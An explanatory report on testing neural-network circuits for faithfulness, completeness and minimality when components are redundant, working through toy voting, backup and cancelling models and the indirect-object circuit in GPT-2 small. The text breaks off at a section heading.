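# Faithfulness, completeness and minimality of neural network circuits with redundant components

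## What a circuit claim says and how it is tested

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that accounts for one of the network's behaviors, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, has proposed many circuits. Each proposal is a claim that the circuit's parts cause the behavior and that the rest of the network hardly matters to it. Researchers test the claim by switching off parts of the network and measuring what the remaining parts can still do.

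*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) proposed three standards for testing circuit claims. A circuit is faithful if it alone performs the behavior about as well as the whole network does, complete if it includes everything the network uses for the behavior, and minimal if it contains nothing unneeded. Later papers still cite these standards, but many use the same names for different measurements. All three standards become hard to apply when a network has redundant components, meaning that some can be removed without hurting performance because the others suffice.

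### The network as a graph

Most circuit research now concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, and every layer adds to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

Two kinds of component make the additions. An attention head takes information from the vectors of earlier tokens and adds a transformed mixture of it to the vector of the current one, which is how the name "Mary" at the start of a sentence can influence the prediction at its end. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the sum for layer i as

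r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where r is the residual stream, a the combined output of the layer's attention heads and m the output of its MLP layer. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

Since every output stays in the sum, a component in layer 5 receives what a component in layer 2 added, and layers 3 and 4 need not pass it on. The network can therefore be drawn as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from each component to every later one that can receive its output. The language model GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In the version of the graph that Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe in their survey, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, its nodes are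 the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph with 11,467 edges for Pythia-160m, a model with the same number of layers and heads. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of the nodes and edges, that is claimed to produce the behavior.

Researchers choose how finely to divide the network. Wang and colleagues treated a head at one token position as a node, so the same head could be inside the circuit at one position and outside it at the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, divided the same models both into heads and MLP layers (234 to 1,188 nodes per model) and into single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). Here, "component" means any node or edge that an experiment can switch off.

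### Ablation

Researchers test a circuit by running the full model and ablating everything outside the circuit, which means replacing the output of those components with something that no longer carries the information of interest. They must choose what to use as the replacement. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Suppose that one head carries "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

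Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. It is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's average output as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built on the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". This average keeps the information that the head outputs a name, but not which name. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would also have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which helps to solve the task.

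Resampling ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other input, such as the sentence about Anna, Paul and Tom. The replacement is therefore a value the network actually produces, which an average may not be. Rai and colleagues give the example of a component whose outputs lie on a circle. The mean of those outputs is at the center, a value that no actual input produces. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) explains a less common variant, optimal ablation, which uses constants that researchers fit by training.

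Researchers disagree about which of these methods is best. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, defend zero ablation as the strictest because a substituted activation can retain traces of the original input. They attribute the noisy results to the circuits, not to zero ablation. The opposite worry is that a harsh replacement breaks the network in ways unrelated to the circuit, and a recent experiment supports this for one kind of mean ablation. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how the model Qwen3-4B learns arbitrary labels for sentences from examples in its prompt. They kept 67 attention heads and the late MLP layers, and replaced the output of every other head at the final position. When they used averages over ordinary text as the replacement, the model's margin in favor of the right label fell from +1.13 to −0.79. Keeping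 a random set of heads gave about the same result (−0.83), as did keeping no heads at all (−0.82), so the test could not distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. The test could distinguish them when the averages came from closely matched prompts, and a slightly larger set of 79 heads then kept about 60% of the margin. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit, and comparing two circuits means little if the methods differ.

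### Noising and denoising

Resampling needs a pair of prompts, and either one can supply the outputs that replace those from the other. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with a clean prompt, "The capital city of France is", which a model completes with "Paris", and a corrupted prompt, "The capital city of Italy is", which it completes with "Rome". Researchers run the model on both prompts and store the output of every component.

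Noising starts from the clean run. The model processes the French prompt again, but with one component's output replaced by its output on the Italian prompt. If "Paris" loses its lead, the component's normal output was necessary for the answer. Denoising starts from the corrupted run. The model processes the Italian prompt, but with one component's output replaced by its output on the French prompt. If "Paris" gains, that output is sufficient to restore the answer, at least in part. A component can pass one test and fail the other.

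### The three criteria in formulas

All three criteria depend on a score for how well a circuit does the task. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". It is positive when the model prefers the right name, and it cancels the effect of components that raise both logits equally. F(C) is the average logit difference over many prompts when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, and F(M) is the same average for the full model M. For GPT-2 small on this task, F(M) is 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Yu and colleagues object that a few extreme prompts can dominate an average of raw differences, so they count correct answers instead.

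Faithfulness requires that

|F(M) − F(C)|

be small. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, for instance, misses the full model's score by 0.46. Many papers rescale the measure so that 1 stands for the full model and 0 for a model with every component ablated. Either way this is a test of sufficiency: the circuit alone is enough.

A circuit can also pass the faithfulness test while explaining only half of what the model does. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two separate chains of components, C₁ and C₂, that do identical work, where the model succeeds if at least one chain does. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, then F(M) = 1 and F(C₁) = 1, so C₁ is perfectly faithful even though it omits C₂, which the model uses just as much. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) argues more generally that many different circuits may reach a given faithfulness, whereas a circuit that is both faithful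 and complete should be relatively unique.

Completeness is meant to catch the missing chain. It requires that circuit and model remain alike under further damage. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K is the circuit with K ablated as well and M∖K is the full model with only K ablated. In the example, take C₁ as the proposed circuit and let K be all of it. The circuit has nothing left and scores 0. The model still has C₂ and scores 1. The incompleteness score is 1, the largest possible, and the claim fails. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, put the underlying idea in terms of relevance: a part of the model is relevant if changing it affects the behavior in at least one ablated version of the model, and a complete circuit contains every relevant part. By that standard a component that is idle in the normal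 model can still belong in the circuit.

Minimality guards against the opposite fault, since the entire network is trivially faithful and complete. For every component v in the circuit there should be some subset K of the other circuit components for which

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. In words: ablate K first, then ablate v too, and the second step must change the score. (The running text of the 2022 paper prints a different formula; the caption to its plot of minimality scores has this one, and the worked example agrees with it.) Now let the circuit be both chains, C₁ and C₂ together, and let v be a link in C₁. Ablating v alone does nothing, because C₂ takes care of the task. Choose K = C₂, however, and v becomes indispensable: the score drops from 1 to 0. The same argument with the chains exchanged covers the links of C₂, so the two chains together are minimal even though half of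 them could go.

Completeness must hold for every subset K, whereas minimality requires only one suitable K for each component. One bad subset therefore refutes completeness, but no sample of good ones proves it, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. If a search finds no suitable K for a component, the component may be idle or the search may have missed the right K. The formula doesn't specify how large a change must be to count.

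### Different tests under the same names

Papers use "necessity" and "completeness" for at least three different experiments. The single-removal test ablates one component v of the full model and measures the drop in performance, F(M) − F(M∖{v}). The whole-circuit removal test ablates the entire circuit and measures the performance of the rest of the model, F(M∖C). The subset comparison, which is how Wang and colleagues defined completeness, removes the same subset K from the circuit and the model and compares their performance, for many choices of K.

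In their survey, Rai and colleagues keep the name completeness for the subset comparison but describe the subsets as random. They define minimality as requiring every component of the circuit to be necessary, and add that other authors call this sparsity. But sparsity usually measures only size. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for their metrics and define minimality as the number of edges in the circuit divided by the number in the model. This ratio doesn't show whether every edge is necessary, because a very small circuit can still contain useless edges and a large one may need all of its edges.

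The meaning of completeness changed because Yu and colleagues judged the subset comparison intractable and random samples of K unreliable, and instead measured how badly the model performs once the whole circuit is removed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both versions and adopts whole-circuit removal. Arora and colleagues also remove the whole circuit, though they cite Wang and colleagues for the metric, and they report the rescaled score that remains. On their scale a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0, so a higher number means a less complete circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the same measurement necessity, as do Li and Subramani, who also subtract the damage from removing a random set of equal size and similar makeup. Gao and Gao call a set of heads "complete" if it keeps its effect on prompts other than those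 used to select it.

The whole-circuit removal test is closely related to the original criterion. When K is the whole circuit, the incompleteness score becomes |F(∅) − F(M∖C)|, which compares a model with everything ablated to a model with only the circuit ablated. When K is empty, the score measures faithfulness. A circuit can pass both tests and still fail for some K in between. For example, suppose a behavior needs component b together with either a or c, and the proposed circuit is {a, b}. The circuit works alone, and the model fails without it because c can do nothing without b. But if only a is ablated, the circuit fails while the full model still works using b and c. The circuit should have included c, but neither of the two simpler tests detects the omission.

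The single-removal test is the weakest of the three when components are redundant, though it takes the least compute and is the most familiar. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found that ablating any one of the heads that retrieve the label removed at most 0.09 of the margin, while ablating the selected set of them together removed 0.74. Noising can instead make each component look essential. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that there are cases in which replacing any single component's output with its value from another prompt reverses the model's decision, while deleting any single component never does. For example, the decision might depend on the sign of the sum of two components that each contribute +2 on one prompt and −1 on another. On the second prompt the sum is −2. Deleting one component changes the sum to −1, which leaves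 the decision unchanged, while giving that component its value from the first prompt changes the sum to +1, which reverses the decision.

If two components can each do a job, ablating only one of them leaves the score unchanged, as does ablating a component that has no part in the job. Someone who saw only these single ablations would conclude that neither of the two matters.

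## Three small models worked by hand: voters, a backup and a cancelling pair

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the failure of single ablations to the idea of causation behind them. Interpretability researchers usually count C as a cause of E if E would not have happened without C. By that standard, when two causes are each sufficient for an effect, neither counts as a cause, because the effect would still happen if one were removed. Mueller recommends deliberately building such causes into small models to check which methods find them. The three models below are small enough to list the score of every possible circuit, so any misleading result comes from the test and not from noise or a poor choice of prompts.

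Mueller uses an example from the philosophy of causation to distinguish simultaneous overdetermination from preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock would break it. If the rocks hit at the same moment, the shattering is overdetermined, meaning that several sufficient causes act at once. If Suzy's rock gets there first, her throw preempts Billy's, meaning that one cause acts and keeps the other from acting. In either case, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in large language models, including the backup heads that Wang and colleagues reported in GPT-2 small, but had not yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in them.

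### Five voters and a quota of three

Model 1 has n identical components, called voters, and performs the behavior if at least a quota of q voters are active. Ablating a voter makes it inactive. F is 1 if the quota is met and 0 if not. The voting arithmetic in this section is this report's own derivation from the definitions of Wang and colleagues.

Let n = 5 and q = 3. Ablating any one voter leaves four, which is enough, so the single-removal test shows no effect for any of them. Any three voters make a faithful circuit, so there are ten such circuits. A researcher who finds {1, 2, 3} gets a perfect faithfulness score but no indication that the other nine exist.

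The whole-circuit removal test doesn't help. Removing the trio leaves voters 4 and 5, who cannot reach the quota, so the rest of the model scores 0. The trio now looks both sufficient and necessary, although the two omitted voters do the same work as the three in the circuit. In general, a circuit of c voters leaves n − c behind and passes this test when n − c < q, or

c > n − q.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) calls a set of components a blocking set if every faithful circuit includes at least one of them. The whole-circuit removal test in Model 1 checks whether the circuit is a blocking set, and any n − q + 1 voters form one. A circuit can pass without containing every faithful circuit. The trio passes because any two trios of five voters share a member, so removing one trio breaks all ten.

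The subset comparison does expose the omission. If K is voter 1, the circuit has two voters left and fails, while the full model has four and succeeds, so the incompleteness score is 1. The score is the same when K is any one or two members of the trio, which accounts for six of its eight subsets. The other two, the empty set and the entire trio, don't expose the omission. They correspond to the faithfulness test and the whole-circuit removal test, respectively.

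### When only a few subsets expose the omission

Suppose that K contains k voters. The circuit still works if c − k ≥ q, and the full model still works if n − k ≥ q. The two differ only when the circuit has too few voters left and the model has enough:

c − q < k ≤ n − q.

Both succeed if K is smaller than this and fail if it is larger. The trio was easy to identify as incomplete because it had no spare voters, so removing one made it fail. A circuit that includes most but not all of the redundant voters is harder to identify. The table shows circuits of different sizes in a model with 11 voters and a quota of 2. All of them are faithful but incomplete.

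| Voters in the circuit (c) | Sizes of K that expose the omission | Subsets that expose it | All subsets | Passes whole-circuit removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | no |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | 6 | 32 | no |
| 9 | 8 and 9 | 10 | 512 | no |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 1,024 | yes |

The circuit in the last row omits only one voter. That voter cannot reach the quota alone, so the circuit passes whole-circuit removal. The omission shows only for the ten of 1,024 subsets K that leave exactly one voter in the circuit, because the full model then has two active voters and the circuit has one.

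Wang and colleagues used three methods to choose K for their circuit, and each works poorly here. One was to draw ten subsets at random. Ten draws from these 1,024 subsets would all miss the omission with probability (1,014/1,024)¹⁰, or about 91%. An even chance of finding it would take 71 draws, and a 95% chance would take 306. Uniform sampling does badly because most subsets contain about half of the circuit. Ten draws would find the omission about 61% of the time if the size of K were chosen first, with every size from 0 to 10 equally likely.

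Another method was to ablate a whole class of components with the same function. All ten voters in the circuit belong to one class, so this again removes the whole circuit.

The remaining method was a greedy search, which builds K one component at a time. At each step it samples some of the circuit's remaining components and adds the one whose removal most changes the circuit's score. The circuit works with two voters, so the first eight removals change nothing and the search has no guidance until the ninth. This is harmless in Model 1 because the voters are identical and any nine will do, provided that the search reaches nine and records the result before a tenth removal makes both sides fail. In a real network, where the voters would be mixed with components that do other jobs, eight unguided choices would probably go wrong.

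A second weakness of the greedy search is that the published algorithm chooses each component using only the circuit's score, although its purpose is to find a large gap between circuit and model. In the earlier example, the behavior needs b together with either a or c, and the proposed circuit is {a, b}. Removing either a or b breaks the circuit, so the algorithm may choose either. If it removes a, the full model still works through c, and the gap reveals that the circuit omits c. If it removes b, the full model fails too, and no later addition to K can create a gap. Calculating the gap for every candidate would avoid this mistake but would also require running the full model each time.

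### All five voters are minimal

With n = 5 and q = 3, the only complete circuit is the one with all five voters. It also passes the minimality test, even though three voters would suffice. For any voter v, K can be any two of the others. Removing K leaves three voters, so the circuit still works. Ablating v as well leaves two, and the score falls from 1 to 0. A three-voter circuit is also minimal, with K empty, so the minimality test does not distinguish between the two circuits. More generally, every faithful circuit of c voters in Model 1 is minimal, because K can always be a set of c − q other voters.

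The same puzzle arises in research on causation, with elections as the example. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern consider a candidate who wins by 11 votes to 0, so that no single vote made a difference. Under the definition they use, from Halpern and Judea Pearl, each voter is still a cause of the victory, because the result would have depended on that vote if five of the others had gone the other way. These five votes correspond to K in the minimality formula. Chockler and Halpern define a voter's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that must change to make that voter's vote decisive. The degree is 1/6 for a vote of 11–0 and 1 for a vote of 6–5.

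The same measure would be useful for circuits. In the full version of Model 1, a voter becomes decisive only after n − q others are removed, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/(n − q + 1). That is 1/3 for five voters with a quota of three and 1/10 for eleven voters with a quota of two. The minimality criterion requires only that a suitable K exists. Reporting the size of the smallest K would distinguish a component that the intact model needs from one that matters only after nine others are removed.

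Not everyone accepts that all the voters are causes. When a candidate receives 15 votes and needs only 8, *What caused what?* (2017) takes the cause to be one set of eight voters and leaves open which of the 6,435 possible sets it is. A faithful trio is this kind of explanation. The completeness criterion agrees instead with Halpern and Pearl's original definition, under which each of the 15 voters is a cause.

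Hadad and colleagues use "minimal" for circuits more like the trio. Even the weakest of their four definitions requires a faithful circuit with at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful. The five voters fail that condition, while a trio meets the strongest definition, that no smaller circuit is faithful. Their basic search algorithm starts with the full model and goes through the components in order, deleting each one if the remainder stays faithful. Applied to the five voters, it would delete the first two on the list and keep the other three, so the order of the list would decide which voters appear in the explanation. A reader who sees a circuit called "minimal" therefore needs to know which definition is meant, because the circuit may contain many redundant components under one definition but not under the other.

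### Other quotas, and votes that add up

With a quota of 1, a single voter is enough. The example by Wang and colleagues of two parallel chains fits this case if each chain counts as one voter. A circuit passes whole-circuit removal only if it contains every voter, so this test catches every omission. No other choice of K catches any, because a circuit of c voters keeps working until all of them are removed. Only one of its 2^c subsets can therefore reveal an omission. Testing is easier when K can contain individual links of a chain. If the circuit is C₁ alone, ablating any link breaks C₁ while C₂ still works in the full model, so every nonempty K exposes the missing chain.

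With a quota of n, every voter is needed, so the single-removal test finds them all and only the full model is faithful. Whole-circuit removal is useless by itself here, because a circuit of one voter passes it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, writes the same two cases as equations for a forest fire. If either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start the fire, the fire's value is the maximum of the two causes' values. If the wood is so wet that both are needed, it is the minimum. Circuit researchers call these cases OR and AND gates, respectively.

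Mueller suggests looking for redundant causes by injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. In Model 1, activating a single voter when all are off produces the behavior only if q = 1, and ablating a single voter when all are on stops it only if q = n. For any quota in between, neither experiment changes the behavior, so a researcher has to change several voters at once to detect their effect. Mueller recognizes that some search over sets may be needed, and proposes greedy search as a compromise because testing every combination is infeasible.

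Now drop the quota and let each voter add a fixed amount to the score. Write W for the total contribution of a set of voters. Then

F(C∖K) = W(C) − W(K) and F(M∖K) = W(M) − W(K).

W(K) cancels in the subtraction, so the incompleteness score is |W(M) − W(C)| for every K. If five voters contribute 0.2 each, a circuit of three scores 0.6, and its gap from the full model stays at 0.4 whichever of the three are ablated. The faithfulness test already detects this omission, so the completeness test adds nothing. But if the circuit omits one voter that contributes +0.2 and another that contributes −0.2, the gap is zero for every K, and even an exhaustive completeness test would miss both.

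Mueller thinks that causes of the same effect in a neural network will often be additive, which would make each of them discoverable. Whether a search finds them depends on the threshold for counting an effect. If a hundred equal voters contribute 1% each and a researcher ignores effects below 2%, the search finds none of them. Mueller makes the general point in reply to the objection that effects in networks are a matter of degree, noting that researchers measure degrees but then use a cutoff to decide which components are in the circuit.

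Many real cases probably lie between a strict quota and pure addition. Mueller describes two neurons that each push a third neuron close to its maximum, so that both together raise it little further. We can imitate this with a score that rises by 1/3 for each of the first three active voters and then stays at 1. Removing any one of five voters still leaves the score unchanged, but removing a whole circuit of three is now more informative. The other two voters produce 2/3 of the full score, which shows that the circuit left something out, whereas under the strict quota they produced 0. The choice of F can therefore decide whether a redundant component is visible. If the remaining components push toward the right answer without quite reaching it, accuracy may hide their effect, but the logit difference would show it.

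Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but more likely to produce parts that look redundant on a narrow set of inputs. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both help a model predict the names of countries. The two neurons could be interchangeable on some question sets, but more varied prompts would show that they do different jobs.

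### A trained model with two sufficient layers

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, trained a small model with this kind of redundancy. Their main subject is parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weight matrices into simple pieces and looks for the fewest that reproduce the network's output on given inputs. They worried that this search would discard redundant mechanisms.

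The small model reads a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign and has to copy the number. It has two attention layers with one head each, then a final projection. During training, Vigouroux and Sharkey dropped each attention layer at random 40% of the time but always kept at least one, so that each layer learned to copy the number on its own. In Model 1's terms, the attention layers are two voters with a quota of 1. The projection has no substitute and serves as a comparison.

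They then ablated each piece once in the circuit that the decomposition had found and once in the full model. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If ablating a piece raised the divergence by more than 0.2 in the circuit but by less than 0.1 in the full model, they concluded that the full model had a substitute that the circuit lacked. Many pieces of the attention layers fit this pattern, so the decomposition had missed redundant mechanisms. The same test on real language models showed no sign of missing parts in a circuit that completes two common lines of Python code, but some evidence of them in a much larger circuit for CSS, the language that sets the style of web pages.

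This is the completeness test with K limited to one component. In Model 1, such a K exposes an omission from a faithful circuit only if c = q, meaning that the circuit has no spare voters. The test is therefore well suited to a method that looks for the fewest pieces, which tends to produce such circuits, but it would miss omissions from a circuit with one or two spares. Vigouroux and Sharkey add that the comparison is reliable only if the substitute compensates almost completely, so they could apply it to only a small fraction of the pieces.

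### A backup held down by the component it replaces

Models 2 and 3 come from a 2024 post on circuit metrics by Niels uit de Bos and Iván Arcuschin, who use zero ablation throughout. Model 2 has two subtasks, each worth half the score. Component A does the first. B₁ normally does the second and also inhibits B₂, which could also do it. Removing B₁ lets B₂ take over.

| Circuit | F | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
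|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B₁, B₂} | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| {A, B₁} | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| {A, B₂} | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| {B₁, B₂} | 0.5 | no | no | yes |
| {A}, {B₁} or {B₂} | 0.5 | no | no | yes |
| no components | 0 | no | no | yes |

(The post marks the empty circuit as complete. By the formula it is not, since for K = ∅ the score is |0 − 1| = 1.)

The circuit {A, B₁} contains everything that is active in a normal run. It is incomplete because ablating B₁ halves the circuit's score but leaves the model's score at 1, since the backup B₂ takes over in the model. Only the circuit that includes B₂ passes all three tests. B₂ passes the minimality test because removing it changes the score once K = {B₁} has been removed.

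{A, B₂} is faithful although B₂ contributes nothing in a normal run. To test this circuit, a researcher must ablate everything outside it, including B₁, which causes B₂ to become active and take over B₁'s job. A high faithfulness score shows what the circuit can do when the rest of the model is ablated, which may differ from what it does when the rest is intact.

The table would be the same if B₁ didn't inhibit B₂ and both were always active, which would be overdetermination instead of preemption. Faithfulness, completeness and minimality depend only on the scores, so they can't distinguish the two cases. A researcher has to compare the output of B₂ before and after ablating B₁. Chockler and Halpern reach a similar conclusion about the bottle. Suzy and Billy have the same role in a causal model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke. If the model also has variables for whose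 rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw is a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition.

Mueller writes that simple ablations would find the preempting cause but not the cause it preempts. In Model 2 they find neither. Ablating B₁ leaves the score at 1 because B₂ compensates fully, and ablating B₂ changes nothing because it was inactive. Ablation would reveal B₁ if B₂ compensated only partially. It would also reveal B₁ if the researcher held B₂ at its normal, inhibited output while ablating B₁, which would lower the score to 0.5. Mueller also expects preemption to be easier to find than overdetermination, and this claim is better supported. Once researchers know about B₁, they can ablate it and see which other components begin to matter. With simultaneous causes, they have no such starting point.

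Uit de Bos and Arcuschin call it a design decision whether a circuit should include its backups, and they see arguments on both sides. Billy's throw did not break the bottle, and by the same reasoning B₂ does not produce the answer in a normal run, so an explanation of that run can leave it out. But someone who wants to remove an ability from a model needs to know about B₂, because deleting B₁ alone would achieve nothing. Vigouroux and Sharkey worry about incomplete circuits for this reason, since making a model forget a fact requires erasing every copy of it. The completeness criterion suits removing an ability, but it can reject a circuit that would explain a normal run well.

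### A pair that cancels

In Model 3, component A does the whole task. Of the two other components, one always outputs +1 and the other always outputs −1, and the model adds all three outputs. The constants cancel, so the answer is right. If only one constant is present, the sum is off by one and the answer is wrong.

| Circuit | F | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, +1, −1} | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
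| {A} | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| {A, +1} or {A, −1} | 0 | no | no | yes |
| {+1, −1}, {+1} or {−1} | 0 | no | no | no |

Two circuits pass all three tests, and one is three times the size of the other. The larger one is minimal because ablating either constant alone ruins the answer. The single-removal test is misleading here in the opposite way from Model 1. Removing either constant alone has the maximal effect even though the model could do without both, whereas removing a single voter in Model 1 had no effect even though all the voters contributed to the answer.

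The circuit {A, −1} fails the completeness test, which suggests that something is missing. Adding +1 would repair it, but so would removing −1. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin trace this to the definition of completeness, which includes the faithfulness test as the case K = ∅. An unfaithful circuit therefore counts as incomplete even if its only fault is a harmful extra component. The score does not indicate what to add or remove. To learn whether a circuit omits something, a researcher should report the result for K = ∅ separately from the results for other subsets.

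The example depends partly on zero ablation. Replacing a constant with its average leaves it unchanged, so under mean ablation {A, −1} would score 1 and the two constants would correctly fail the minimality test. The problem would remain under mean ablation for a pair whose outputs vary together, such as +s and −s where s changes from prompt to prompt, because averaging one of them would leave an error that depends on s.

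The result also depends on how finely researchers divide the network. If they treat the two constants as one component, O, then removing O changes nothing, whether or not A is present, so the circuit {A, O} is not minimal. Splitting O into its two halves makes the circuit for the same computation minimal. This is the opposite of what one would hope, since a finer division should make unneeded parts easier to spot.

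Uit de Bos and Arcuschin also give an example in which dividing a minimal circuit more finely makes it non-minimal, but the example fails under the formal definition. They add a component Σ that sums the two constants before A's output joins them. They argue that Σ is unnecessary because removing it is like removing both constants at once. That is true when K is empty. But when K = {+1}, the −1 reaches the output through Σ and makes the answer wrong. Removing Σ corrects the answer and changes the score from 0 to 1, so Σ passes the minimality test. A simpler example would be a component with a working half and an idle half, which is minimal as a whole but not once the halves are separated.

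Hadad and colleagues describe faithfulness as monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This holds for the voting model but not for Model 3, where {A} is faithful and {A, −1} is not. They prove that when faithfulness is monotonic, deleting components one at a time until no single one can be removed leaves a circuit from which no group can be removed either. Without monotonicity, the search can stop too early. In Model 3, every single deletion breaks the full model, so the search would stop at once and return all three components.

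They show the same problem in a small logic network that outputs the exclusive-or of its components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One component carries the right answer, x₂, and two others each carry a second input, x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the network outputs x₂. Removing any one of the three components breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a faithful circuit with a single component.

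The obvious remedy is to test groups as well as single components, and uit de Bos and Arcuschin recommend computing minimality for every subset. There are two ways to do this, and they treat redundancy very differently. Hadad and colleagues define a circuit as subset-minimal if removing any group of components makes it unfaithful. This definition rules out the cancelling pair, but it also rules out the five voters, since two of them can be removed, and the backup in Model 2. In the voting and backup models, no circuit is both complete and subset-minimal, except when the voting quota is n.

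The alternative is to keep the set K from the original definition but apply the test to groups. For every group V in the circuit, there should be some K outside V such that, once K has been removed, removing V changes the score. The cancelling pair fails because removing both constants changes nothing, whether or not A is present. Every group of voters passes, and so does every group in Model 2 that includes the backup. This version gives the intended answer in all three models, but it requires searching over K for each of the 2^c − 1 groups in a circuit of c components.

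## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

While tracing a circuit in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found three attention heads that supplied the answer. Unexpectedly, ablating all three hardly reduced the model's performance. Other parts of the network could evidently supply the answer too, so the researchers developed the three criteria to test for what else they had missed.

The figures below come from the November 2022 preprint by Wang and colleagues, which lists 26 heads by number. The paper was published at ICLR 2023, where the abstract in the conference listing gives the number of heads as 28, in the same seven classes. Their abstract for NeurIPS 2022 also gives 28, so that count probably comes from an earlier draft.

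The prompts came from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. Each template introduced the two names in either order, so always choosing the first name would not work. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, but most of the remainder went to words other than the two names, and the logit difference does not include those words.

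### From the repeated name to the answer

The circuit is thought to find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found it by working backward from the logits with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a normal prompt, but replaced one attention head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names and held every other head at its normal output. Because the other heads stayed fixed, any change in the logit difference measured that head's direct effect on the logits. They then repeated the procedure with the heads they had found as the target, to see which earlier heads influenced them.

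| Class | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record on each word which word came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same thing by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
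| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over from the name movers when those are ablated |

The three name movers are heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. On average they direct 59% of their attention to the right name, and they copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues tested this by computing what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared to less than 20% for an average head.

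The name movers attend to "Mary" because four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") reduce their attention to the other name. These heads send two signals, one about which name occurs twice and one about where it first occurred. By substituting outputs from prompts in which one or both signals were wrong, Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference was roughly

2.31p + 0.99t,

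where p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted, and t is 1 if the name signal is correct, −1 if it is inverted and 0 if it refers to an unrelated name. The formula was off by an average of 7% of the normal logit difference. The two signals therefore behave much like voters who each add a fixed amount, with position worth more than twice as much as the name.

The position signal begins at the second "John", where two classes of attention heads detect the repetition. Duplicate token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", because a previous token head has recorded there that the preceding word is "John". Three of these seven heads, which Wang and colleagues call fuzzy, have less distinct attention patterns.

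If this account is right, repeating the correct name as well should make the model worse at predicting it. Wang and colleagues tested this without ablating anything, by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name received the higher logit on 23% of prompts instead of 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The result supports the role of duplicate detection, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

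The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that they make the model less confident to limit the penalty when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later gave a more general explanation. These heads lower the score of a word that appeared earlier in the text when the model is already predicting it, which improves predictions on ordinary text.

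### Ablating the name movers

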